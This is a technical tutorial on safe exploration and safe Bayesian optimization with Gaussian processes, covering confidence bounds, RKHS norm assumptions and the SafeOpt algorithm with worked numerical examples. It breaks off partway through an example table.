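# Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

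## The problem of safe trials and the Gaussian process model

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experiment without letting any experiment go badly wrong. An engineer tuning a quadrotor's flight controller faces this problem because a bad setting can crash the aircraft. A physician looking for a good pattern of electrical stimulation after a spinal cord injury faces it too, because some patterns hurt the patient. Both have to try a setting to find out what it does, and each trial carries a risk of harm.

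One family of methods starts from a few trusted settings and works outward. These methods assume that similar settings have similar effects, which they express with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. After each measurement, the GP gives a prediction and an error bar for every untried setting. The methods allow a setting to be tried only if even the pessimistic end of its error bar is acceptable. The same idea extends to moving systems such as robots, which must also be able to get back from wherever they have gone. For these systems, researchers combine GPs with Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities whose steady decrease proves that a system settles at its target.

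### What a safe trial is

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, gave the problem a form that much later work has kept. There is a set $D$ of possible decisions and an unknown function $f$ on it. In round $t$ the learner picks a decision $x_t$ and observes $y_t = f(x_t) + n_t$, where $n_t$ is noise. The learner wants to find a decision with a high value of $f$, subject to one condition:

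$$f(x_t) \ge h \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

The number $h$ is the safety threshold. Since $f$ is unknown, so is the set of decisions that satisfy the condition. In this simplest version, $f$ is both the objective to maximize and the measure of safety. Engineers often need separate functions for the two, for example to improve tracking accuracy while limiting overshoot. They then model each function with its own GP.

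The condition applies to $f(x_t)$, the value without noise. The survey *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the limit on the noisy value that the experiment produces. The choice hardly matters for the hardware if the noise is sensor error, but if the noise is a gust of wind, the noisy value determines whether the drone breaks, so a guarantee about $f$ needs some extra margin.

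Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, *all* trials in a run are safe, where the user picks the failure probability $\delta$. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each trial separately. If each trial were independently safe with probability 0.95, a learner would complete a hundred trials without a failure only about 0.6% of the time.

Constrained optimization is a similar problem with a much weaker requirement. As Stenger and colleagues define it, only the final solution has to satisfy the constraint, and the search may violate it along the way. An engineer can tune a controller like that in simulation, or on a rig that a bad run won't damage. Some methods are stricter and allow only a fixed number of failures. Others deal with crashes, in which a failed experiment returns no measurement, only the fact that it failed. None of these methods is suitable when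 a single failure would end the project.

Safety on average is not enough either. Learning by trial is usually measured by cumulative regret, the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, prove that the regret per round of a GP method tends to zero. This is a good property, but a learner can have it and still fail forever, as long as failures become rare enough. For example, a learner that wrecks 100 drones in its first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in its first million has cut its failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, even though it keeps wrecking drones.

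Averaging over uncertainty about the environment can make an unsafe course of action look safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example of this with two equally likely versions of an environment. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. In reality, there is a fifty percent chance that the door is locked and the robot stays there until its battery runs out.

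### Why a seed set and a smoothness assumption are unavoidable

Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions about $f$. For any set of measurements, however large, and any decision $x$ not among them, some function agrees with every measurement but drops below $h$ at $x$. If $f$ may be discontinuous, even a point close to a measured one could be unsafe, since the value could be 1 at $x = 0$ and −100 at $x = 0.001$. Data alone therefore never show that an untried point is safe, and a cautious learner would repeat its old trials forever.

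Safe exploration methods have no data before the first trial, so they all require a seed set of one or more decisions known to be safe before learning starts. The seed may come from a controller already in use or from a rough model of the system. The safety theorems assume that the seed is safe, so they do not rule out failure in the first experiment if that assumption is wrong.

The seed gives a place to stand, and a regularity assumption lets the learner step off it. The plainest one is a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the function can change with distance:

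$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x, x').$$

Suppose $f(x') = 1$, the threshold is 0 and $L = 2$. Then every point within a distance of 0.5 from $x'$ is safe, because $f$ cannot fall below the threshold there. A measurement at the edge of this region can certify points farther out, and repeating this can expand the region further.

The steepest part of a function on $D$ determines its Lipschitz constant, so a learner relying on that constant must assume the function could be that steep anywhere. Srinivas and colleagues regard the constant as too coarse for efficient optimization, because performance bounds based on it alone degrade quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

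Moldovan and Abbeel identified the same need through a different argument. Researchers usually treat the unknown parts of an environment as independent because that keeps the computation manageable. Under independence, however, visiting one state gives the learner no information about its neighbour, so it has to go there to find out. To learn about a state before visiting it, the learner needs correlated beliefs, which a Gaussian process conveniently provides.

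### Gaussian processes, kernels and lengthscales

A GP is a collection of random variables, one for each point $x$, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is specified by a mean function and a kernel. The mean function gives the expected value at each point before any data, and is usually set to zero. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two points. The kernel matters far more than the mean because it determines how much we learn about the value at $x'$ from a measurement at $x$.

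The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The parameter $\ell$ is the lengthscale, the distance over which values stay correlated. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, and at three it is about 0.01. Functions drawn from this GP have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption for a physical machine.

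The Matérn family relaxes this with a second parameter $\nu$. Small values of $\nu$ give rough functions, and as $\nu$ grows the kernel approaches the squared exponential. The general formula contains a Bessel function, but for $\nu = 3/2$ it reduces to $(1+r)e^{-r}$ with $r = \sqrt{3}\,\|x-x'\|/\ell$. According to Stenger and colleagues, this version, with a short lengthscale, is the most common in safe optimization on hardware.

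Now suppose the learner has measured at points $x_1, \dots, x_T$, collected the results in a vector $y_T$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Write $K_T$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and $k_T(x)$ for the vector of kernel values between the measured points and a new point $x$. The distribution of $f(x)$ given the data is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

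$$\mu_T(x) = k_T(x)^\top (K_T + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_T,$$

$$\sigma_T^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_T(x)^\top (K_T + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_T(x).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, in which nearby points usually count most. The variance starts at its prior value $k(x,x)$ and shrinks according to how well the measured points cover $x$. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, but this is no obstacle when each measurement is a flight or a stimulation session, because there are few of them.

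The variance formula does not contain $y_T$. With the kernel held fixed, the error bars therefore depend on where the learner measured, not on the values it observed. A surprising result moves the mean, but the error bars are as narrow as they would be after an expected result. The GP thus has no built-in way to detect a wrong kernel, so somebody has to choose the kernel well or add a check.

The choice of kernel and the Lipschitz constant are related assumptions. For sufficiently smooth kernels, such as the squared exponential and the Matérn with $\nu > 2$, Srinivas and colleagues bound the probability that a function drawn from the GP has a slope steeper than a given $L$ somewhere in a bounded region. This probability falls very fast as $L$ grows. Sui and colleagues use both assumptions in their safety proof, where $f$ is a fixed function with a known Lipschitz constant and a bounded RKHS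 norm, which measures the function's complexity relative to the kernel.

### Bayesian optimization and the origins of the safe version

Bayesian optimization is a way to find the best setting of a black box in few trials when each trial takes much time or money. It fits a GP to all results so far, computes how useful a trial of each candidate would be, runs the most useful trial, adds the result to the data, and repeats. In their survey, Stenger and colleagues trace the idea to 1964 and its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned the gait of a walking robot. Stenger and colleagues count 110 papers that report tuning controllers or robots this way on real hardware.

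The rule for usefulness that matters most for safe exploration is GP-UCB, the upper-confidence-bound rule of Srinivas and colleagues. It selects

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in D}\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t^{1/2}\, \sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

the point with the highest optimistic estimate. The factor $\beta_t^{1/2}$ is the confidence multiplier, the number of standard deviations by which the estimate exceeds the mean. Optimism makes the search efficient and also makes it dangerous, because a point can win on uncertainty alone. Sui and colleagues ran the rule on a data set of film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold and *Return of the Jedi* as the seed for one user. GP-UCB moved from *Star Wars* to *Men in Black* and *A Close Shave*, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. With films that costs an evening. The safe methods keep the GP and the error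 bars and turn to the pessimistic end to decide what is allowed.

The methods came from separate literatures. Srinivas and colleagues studied bandit problems, in which a learner makes a series of choices with noisy rewards, and showed how to turn a GP's error bars into performance bounds. Moldovan and Abbeel studied Markov decision processes, in which each action moves the system to a new state. They based safety on ergodicity, the property that every state is reachable from every other, and allowed only behaviour after which the system can still return home with a chosen probability. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) was motivated by combustion engines and gas turbines, for which engineers want an accurate model rather than a maximum. Its method trains a GP classifier to tell safe regions from unsafe ones and uses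 an entropy criterion to find informative measurements. The paper derives an upper bound on the probability of failure and tests the method on a simple task, balancing an inverted pendulum. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) extended this work to time series, and *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe et al.) applied safe active learning to a real engine. Also in 2015, Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, the safe counterpart of GP-UCB. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined SafeOpt's approach with the requirement that the system can always return.

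### One measurement, worked through

An example with a single data point shows how certification works. The function has one variable, and its GP model has a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01. The safety threshold is $h = 0$. Before any measurement, the GP has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere. The pessimistic estimate, which is the mean minus 2 standard deviations, is then −2 at every point. This is below the threshold, so the model cannot certify any point as safe and the first safe trial has to come from the seed.

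Let the seed be $x = 0$, and let the measurement there return $y = 1$. The matrix in the formulas is now the single number 1.01, and they become

$$\mu(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \frac{e^{-x^2}}{1.01}.$$

| $x$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound (mean − 2 × standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
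| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

The lower bound crosses the threshold where $\mu(x) = 2\sigma(x)$, which gives $e^{-x^2} \approx 0.81$ and $x \approx 0.46$. By symmetry, the learner may try any point between −0.46 and 0.46. It may not try $x = 1$, even though the best guess there is 0.60, well above the threshold, because the error bar is so wide that a value near −1 remains plausible.

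If a second cautious trial, at $x = 0.4$, also gives an observation of 1, the lower bound stays positive up to about $x = 0.97$, roughly twice as far to the right as after the first trial.

The boundary depends just as heavily on choices made before the first trial. With a multiplier of 3 instead of 2, one measurement is enough to certify points only up to 0.31. A Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$, at the original multiplier and lengthscale, also gives about 0.31. With the original kernel and multiplier, the reach is proportional to the lengthscale, so it is 0.92 for a lengthscale of 2 and 0.23 for a lengthscale of 0.5. The data in every case are a single reading of 1 at the origin, which is not enough to distinguish these kernels. An engineer who assumes a lengthscale of 1 when 0.5 is correct will try points between 0.23 and 0.46 that the correct model would have ruled out.

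## Confidence bounds and the norm that sets their width

The multiplier of 2 in that example was chosen for convenience and comes with no guarantee. If the GP model is right, the true value at a given point lies below the mean minus 2 standard deviations with probability 2.3%. If the learner had a thousand candidates with independent errors, about 23 of the lower bounds would be too high, and a learner searching for new points that clear the threshold could easily pick one of them. The learner also recomputes every bound after each trial, which creates new chances for error.

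### Every point and every trial at once

To certify safety, the intervals have to hold at all points and in all rounds together:

$$\Pr\left\{\, |f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \beta_t^{1/2}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in D \text{ and all } t \ge 1 \right\} \ge 1-\delta.$$

Because "for all" is inside the probability, every lower bound is correct in every round of any run where the event occurs. In such a run, a learner that only tries points whose lower bound is above $h$ never makes an unsafe trial, however it chooses among those points.

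This argument is not specific to GPs. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) simply assume an inequality of this kind for their model of a robot's dynamics. They call such a model well calibrated and point out that any well-calibrated model is sufficient for safety.

For a finite set $D$, Srinivas and colleagues obtain the inequality by adding up failure probabilities. A Gaussian variable strays more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. Give round $t$ the share $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the failure probability (the shares add up to $\delta$), and divide each share equally among the points. This gives

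$$\beta_t = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\,\delta}\right).$$

With a thousand points and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier in round 100 is 6.3. Because it depends on the number of points only through a logarithm, a million points would raise it only to 7.3. On a continuous domain the sum would be infinite, so Srinivas and colleagues lay a grid over the domain, refine it each round, and use a bound on the slopes of functions drawn from the GP to cover the points in between.

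### Bayesian and frequentist guarantees

The figure of 6.3 is valid if $f$ is a random draw from the GP with exactly the kernel the engineer chose, and the noise is Gaussian with known variance. In this Bayesian reading, the 5% failure probability is an average over functions as well as noise. If a factory built machines whose response functions were draws from this GP, at most 5% of the machines would ever have an interval fail.

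An engineer, though, usually wants a guarantee for one particular machine. On the frequentist reading, $f$ is fixed and only the noise is random, so the guarantee has to hold for every function in a stated class. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control requires this version, because a robust controller has to work for every system inside the interval, and that covers the real system only if it lies inside too. The GP no longer represents a belief about $f$. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, call it only an aid to algorithm design.

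The Bayesian reading allows narrower intervals at the points the learner tries. If the prior is right, the posterior stays right however the learner chose those points, so the intervals there don't have to be widened to cover all thousand candidates. Srinivas and colleagues show that the multiplier at those points can drop the factor $|D|$, lowering it from 6.3 to 5.0 in the example. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) still assumes a function drawn from the GP and uses the smaller multiplier to decide when a search may stop. The smaller multiplier helps less in safe exploration, because certifying a safe set requires a claim about points that nobody has tried yet.

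### The norm of a function

The class of functions in the frequentist guarantee comes from the kernel. Fix a point $x_i$ and look at $k(\cdot, x_i)$ as a function of its other argument. For the squared exponential kernel this is a bell-shaped bump centred at $x_i$. Now take weighted sums of such bumps,

$$f = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(\cdot, x_i), \qquad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j).$$

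The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of all these sums and their limits, and $\|f\|_k$ is the RKHS norm. The GP's posterior mean is such a sum, with one bump at each measured point.

A function that wiggles has a larger norm than a broad hill of the same height. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Take two such bumps with lengthscale 1, one centered at 0 and the other at 1. Their sum is a broad hill of height 1.76 and norm 1.79, so its norm is about equal to its height. Their difference rises on one side and dips on the other. It has height 0.56 and norm 0.89, so its norm is 1.59 times its height.

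Sharp drops increase the norm the most. A function that equals 1 at one point and 0 at another must have a norm of at least 1.26 if the points lie one lengthscale apart, 2.1 at half a lengthscale, and 10 at a tenth of a lengthscale. Assuming $\|f\|_k \le B$ with $B = 5$ therefore rules out a drop from 1 to 0 over a tenth of a lengthscale anywhere in the domain.

The general rule behind these numbers follows in two steps. The RKHS has an inner product with the reproducing property $\langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle_k = f(x)$, so evaluating a function at $x$ is the same as taking its inner product with the bump at $x$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

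$$|f(x)-f(x')| = |\langle f,\, k(\cdot,x)-k(\cdot,x')\rangle_k| \le \|f\|_k\, d_k(x,x'),$$

$$d_k(x,x') = \sqrt{k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')}.$$

The kernel metric $d_k$ is a distance that is small when two points are nearly the same under the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel with unit variance, $d_k$ is at most the ordinary distance divided by $\ell$, so $B/\ell$ is a Lipschitz constant for $f$. For the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$, the constant is $\sqrt{3}B/\ell$.

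The same inequality also bounds the size of $f$, since $|f(x)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. With unit prior variance, assuming $B = 1$ means that $f$ stays between −1 and 1. This is a strong assumption, because the only function of norm 1 that equals 1 at the seed is the kernel function centred there.

The two readings do not overlap because, as Srinivas and colleagues note, a function drawn from the GP has infinite RKHS norm with probability 1. Such a draw is an infinite sum of basis functions, each scaled by its own standard normal variable. Its squared norm is the sum of the squares of those variables, which diverges. The functions that a GP predicts are thus smoother than functions drawn from it, and neither guarantee implies the other.

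### Information gain

Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof splits the error of the posterior mean into a part caused by sensor noise and a part that would remain even with a perfect sensor, because the data leave gaps. The second part is at most $B\,\sigma_t(x)$, which is why the norm bound $B$ appears in the multiplier that sets the width of the error bar. This also gives the posterior standard deviation a meaning that doesn't depend on any prior belief about $f$.

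The other part comes from noise, and here the learner's freedom causes trouble. It picks each point in the light of earlier noisy readings, so the errors in its data need not average out as they would in a fixed design. How badly they can add up depends on how many independent things the data reveal about $f$. Srinivas and colleagues measure this by information gain. For measurements at a set of points $A$ with kernel matrix $K_A$, the gain is

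$$I(y_A; f) = \tfrac12 \ln\det\!\left(I + \sigma^{-2}K_A\right), \qquad \gamma_T = \max_{|A| = T} I(y_A; f).$$

The information gain is the sum, over the measurements, of $\tfrac12\ln(1 + \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\sigma^2)$. Each term is large where the model was uncertain before the measurement. In the earlier example, with noise variance 0.01, the measurement at the seed contributes 2.31 nats. A second measurement at 0.4 would add 1.41 nats, while repeating the one at the seed would add only 0.34.

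Finding the best set $A$ is computationally hard. But if the learner always measures where the posterior standard deviation is largest, its information gain is at least 63% of the maximum. Dividing that gain by 0.63 gives an upper bound on $\gamma_T$. The learner can compute this bound before the first trial because the posterior standard deviation does not depend on the readings.

For growth over long runs, Srinivas and colleagues proved these upper bounds in $d$ dimensions:

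- squared exponential kernel: $\gamma_T = O\big((\log T)^{d+1}\big)$
- Matérn kernel with $\nu > 1$: $\gamma_T = O\big(T^{\,d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log T\big)$

For $\nu = 2.5$ the power of $T$ is 0.29 in one dimension and 0.71 in three. A rougher kernel leaves more to learn about the function, so noise can cause errors in more ways. Fiedler and colleagues point out that these rates are of little use to a control engineer, who needs a specific number for a run of fifty trials.

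### The multipliers compared

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first frequentist bound, and Sui and colleagues adopted it for SafeOpt:

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ bounds the squared norm, unlike in most later papers. The noise must have mean zero given the history and never exceed $\sigma$, which rules out Gaussian noise. For $B = 1$, $\gamma = 5$, $t = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\beta = 658{,}701$ and a multiplier of 811.6.

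That number makes the method useless as written. After the single reading of 1 at the seed, the lower bound there would be about −80. Even if the multiplier stayed fixed, it would take more than 6,500 repeats of the same trial to lift that bound above zero. Much of the excess arises because the published formula uses one simple expression to cover all the conditions at the end of the proof. For these values, those conditions already hold with a multiplier of about 94.

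A far better bound was available by 2013 in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, but few people noticed it. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) proves a bound roughly equivalent to a corollary in the thesis and notes that central papers on the problem, including Chowdhury and Gopalan's, never cited it. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) also extends Abbasi-Yadkori's earlier methods to an RKHS, and calls the original frequentist bound "quite loose".

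The version that the field took up was Chowdhury and Gopalan's:

$$\text{multiplier} = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))},$$

where $B$ now bounds the norm itself. They assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise with mean zero given the history and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. This includes Gaussian noise and any zero-mean noise confined between $-R$ and $R$. The same assumption underlies the thesis and the work of Fiedler and colleagues. Later papers on safe exploration often use a variant with a larger constant, $B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$.

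In every row of the table, $\gamma = 5$, $t = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\sigma = R = 0.1$, and $B$ is an upper bound on the norm.

| Multiplier | Noise | $B = 1$ | $B = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\gamma\ln^3(t/\delta)}$ | Never exceeds $\sigma$ | 811.6 | 811.7 |
| $B + R\sqrt{2(\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta))}$ | Sub-Gaussian | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| $B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$ | Sub-Gaussian | 2.2 | 11.2 |
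| $B + \sqrt{2(\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta))}$ (rescaled, see below) | Sub-Gaussian | 5.2 | 14.2 |

In SafeOpt's original formula, the noise term is so much larger than $B$ that $B$ makes no visible difference. In the later formulas, a large $B$ dominates the width, so an engineer who uses them needs to estimate the norm carefully.

The small multipliers 1.4 and 2.2 do not guarantee narrow intervals, because the width also depends on the posterior standard deviation. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets the noise variance *inside the GP* to $1 + 2/T$ for a run of $T$ rounds, however little noise the real sensor has. With $T = 100$, this raises the posterior standard deviation at the seed after one reading from 0.10 to 0.71, so the interval there is about ±1.0 despite the small multiplier.

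Rescaling the kernel in the theorem lets the GP use the true noise variance $R^2$ and gives the last row of the table, where $R$ no longer appears outside $\gamma$. $R$ should not appear there, because at a point measured once, the posterior standard deviation and the typical error caused by noise are both almost exactly $R$. A 95% interval at that point therefore needs close to 2 standard deviations, no matter how small $R$ is.

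The $4\sigma$ form fails this check if the GP also uses $\sigma^2$ as its noise variance. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a single measurement, it gives a multiplier of 1.1, which noise alone exceeds in about 26% of cases. The figure of 2.2 therefore does not prove that the customary multiplier of 2 is nearly rigorous.

In the one-reading example, a multiplier of 5.2 lets the learner go 0.16 to either side of the seed, compared with 0.46 for a multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 14.2, the value for $B = 10$, the learner needs three readings of 1 at the seed before the GP certifies even that point. Assuming $\gamma = 5$ is optimistic for a sensor this precise, since 99 repeated readings at a single point already give $\gamma = 4.6$. At $\gamma = 20$, the rescaled formula gives a multiplier of 7.9 for $B = 1$.

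### Bounds computed from the data

Fiedler and colleagues noticed that a controller needs its error bars only after the data are in. There is then no reason to plug in $\gamma$, the worst case over all possible sets of points, when one can compute the corresponding quantity for the points actually measured:

$$\text{multiplier} = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(K_N + \bar\lambda I\right) - 2\ln\delta}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\{1,\lambda\},$$

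where $\lambda$ is the noise variance set in the GP. Nobody can evaluate this before the experiment, but a safe learner can update it after each trial.

One test of the bound used 50 random functions with known norms. For each function, it used 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy readings, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the interval. For the squared exponential kernel, the average multiplier on the standard deviation was 4.20 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 4.88 at $\delta = 0.0001$, so reducing the failure probability by a factor of 1,000 raised the multiplier by less than 0.7. The Matérn values were about 0.1 higher. The function stayed inside the interval in every repetition, even at $\delta = 0.1$, where the bound allows a 10% failure rate.

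This is good evidence that the multipliers are usable, but weaker evidence that they are tight. A guarantee for all functions has to cover the worst one, and a random generator may never produce anything like it, a limitation noted in the paper. As stated, the theorem allows any positive noise variance in the GP, but its noise term shrinks with $R$, so it fails the one-measurement check above when the sensor is very precise. The rescaled form avoids this problem.

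### When the noise is not sub-Gaussian

All the sub-Gaussian bounds need noise that averages to zero. A sensor with a constant offset violates this assumption, as does a steady crosswind treated as noise. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) raises this objection and derives an interval that holds with certainty, assuming only a hard limit on the size of the disturbance, which may be biased, correlated or adversarial.

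Deterministic bounds need not be wider than GP bounds. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) reports one comparison with readings on a grid, noise of at most 5 and a norm bound of 1,200. The best deterministic interval was 20 units wide on average, and the GP interval was 1,090. Doubling the norm bound widened the deterministic interval to 24 and the GP interval to 2,158. The GP interval multiplies the norm bound by a standard deviation that does not depend on the measured values, whereas the deterministic method discards every function inconsistent with them. One setting with a very large norm is little evidence about typical cases, but it does show how much wider than necessary a GP interval can be when $B$ is large.

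Other work keeps the probability and changes what it assumes about the noise. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) treats noise with a hard limit whose variance differs from point to point, as when a drone's readings get worse at high speed. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, keep the gaps in the data and the noise as two separate terms,

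$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le B\,\tilde\sigma_t(x) + \eta_t(x),$$

where $\tilde\sigma_t$ is the posterior standard deviation with the noise contribution taken out, and $\eta_t$ depends on the kind of noise. They derive $\eta_t$ for sub-Gaussian noise, for noise with a hard limit, for the heavier-tailed sub-exponential noise, and for noise of which the engineer knows only the variance.

The confidence bounds are much wider when only the variance of the noise is known. The proof uses a grid, and with a thousand grid points, $\delta = 0.05$ and a guarantee for a single round, the factor on the noise term is 200 in that case, compared with 4.8 for sub-Gaussian noise. As $\delta$ shrinks, the sub-Gaussian factor grows only as $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, while the variance-only factor grows as $\sqrt{1/\delta}$, so a very small failure probability soon becomes impractical to guarantee without some knowledge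 of the tails.

All of these refinements still depend on $B$. Fiedler and colleagues defend the norm bound as at least interpretable, unlike a constant multiplier chosen by feel, but they leave to future work how to turn engineering knowledge into a value of $B$. Exact readings $y$ at points with kernel matrix $K$ imply that the norm is at least $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y}$. They can therefore be used to detect a $B$ that is too small, but not to confirm that $B$ is large enough, because functions of arbitrarily large norm fit the same readings. Methods that estimate $B$ from data therefore need a further assumption.

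## The certified safe set and how SafeOpt enlarges it

Valid confidence intervals determine which points a learner may try, but the learner still needs a rule for choosing among them. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, divides its trials between enlarging the set of points it may try and finding the best point in that set. The user supplies a finite set $D$ of candidates, a kernel and noise level, a Lipschitz constant $L$, a threshold $h$ and a seed set $S_0$.

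### One round of SafeOpt

At the start of round $t$, the GP gives each point $x$ a confidence interval $Q_t(x)$. SafeOpt keeps only the part that also lies in all earlier intervals:

$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x).$$

The starting interval $C_0(x)$ is $[h, \infty)$ for seed points and the whole real line for all others. If every interval contains $f(x)$, so does their intersection, so intersecting them preserves the guarantee. Without the intersection, an interval could widen or shift downward between rounds, because the multiplier grows and each measurement changes the mean. The drawback is that SafeOpt never corrects a lower bound that was too high.

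Write $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ for the lower and upper ends of $C_t(x)$, and $w_t(x)$ for its width. The certified safe set is

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\}.$$

A point $x'$ enters the set if some certified point $x$ has a lower bound high enough that $f$ cannot fall below $h$ between $x$ and $x'$. The set never shrinks because the lower bounds never decrease.

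SafeOpt then picks out two groups of certified points. The possible maximizers could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x')\}.$$

The expanders could enlarge the certified set if their values turned out to be as high as their upper bounds allow:

$$G_t = \{x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in D \setminus S_t\}.$$

The formulas for $S_t$ and $G_t$ differ mainly in which confidence bound they use. SafeOpt uses the pessimistic lower bound in $S_t$ to decide which points are safe to try, and the optimistic upper bound in $G_t$ to decide which of those points might enlarge the safe set.

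The next trial is the point in $G_t \cup M_t$ with the widest interval. Choosing the most uncertain point of the whole certified set would be just as safe but would waste trials on mediocre points that cannot help the set grow. With most common kernels, the widest intervals lie at the edge of the certified set, so early trials mainly push the edge outward. Once readings there come close to the threshold, the algorithm alternates between the edge and the promising interior points. For a requested accuracy $\varepsilon$, the run can stop once no interval in $G_t \cup M_t$ is wider than $\varepsilon$. SafeOpt then returns $\hat{x}_t$, the certified point with the highest lower bound.

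Much of the later work keeps this design. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses the same two groups to choose its trials. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the GP's error bars but still returns the certified point with the best lower bound.

### The best reachable point

To say how well a safe learner can do, suppose it could learn $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ at every point of some set $S$. It could then certify the points in

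$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Sui and colleagues call $R_\varepsilon$ the reachability operator. Applying it to the seed set again and again until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The target for SafeOpt is the best value in that set,

$$f^*_\varepsilon = \max_{x \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(x),$$

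which can be far below the global maximum.

No safe learner that relies on $L$ alone can expand beyond $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$. Even if $f$ is known exactly on this set, it could be the lowest function that matches those values and has Lipschitz constant $L$. That function is below $h$ at every point outside the set, since otherwise the operator would have added the point. The learner therefore cannot certify any outside point as safe, even if the true $f$ is high there.

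The following example shows how the safe set grows and where it stops. Let $D$ be the points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 4, with threshold $h = 0$ and $L = 1$. The only seed is $x = 0$, where $f$ is 0.6. From there, $f$ rises in a straight line to 0.8 at $x = 0.5$, falls to −0.4 at $x = 2$, and climbs to 1.6 at $x = 4$. The noise has standard deviation 0.05 and the multiplier is 2, so one reading leaves an interval of about ±0.1. For simplicity, assume that each reading equals the true value, and count only the points certified safe by readings already taken.

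| Point tried | True value | Lower bound | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| 1.3, after four readings | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.4 |

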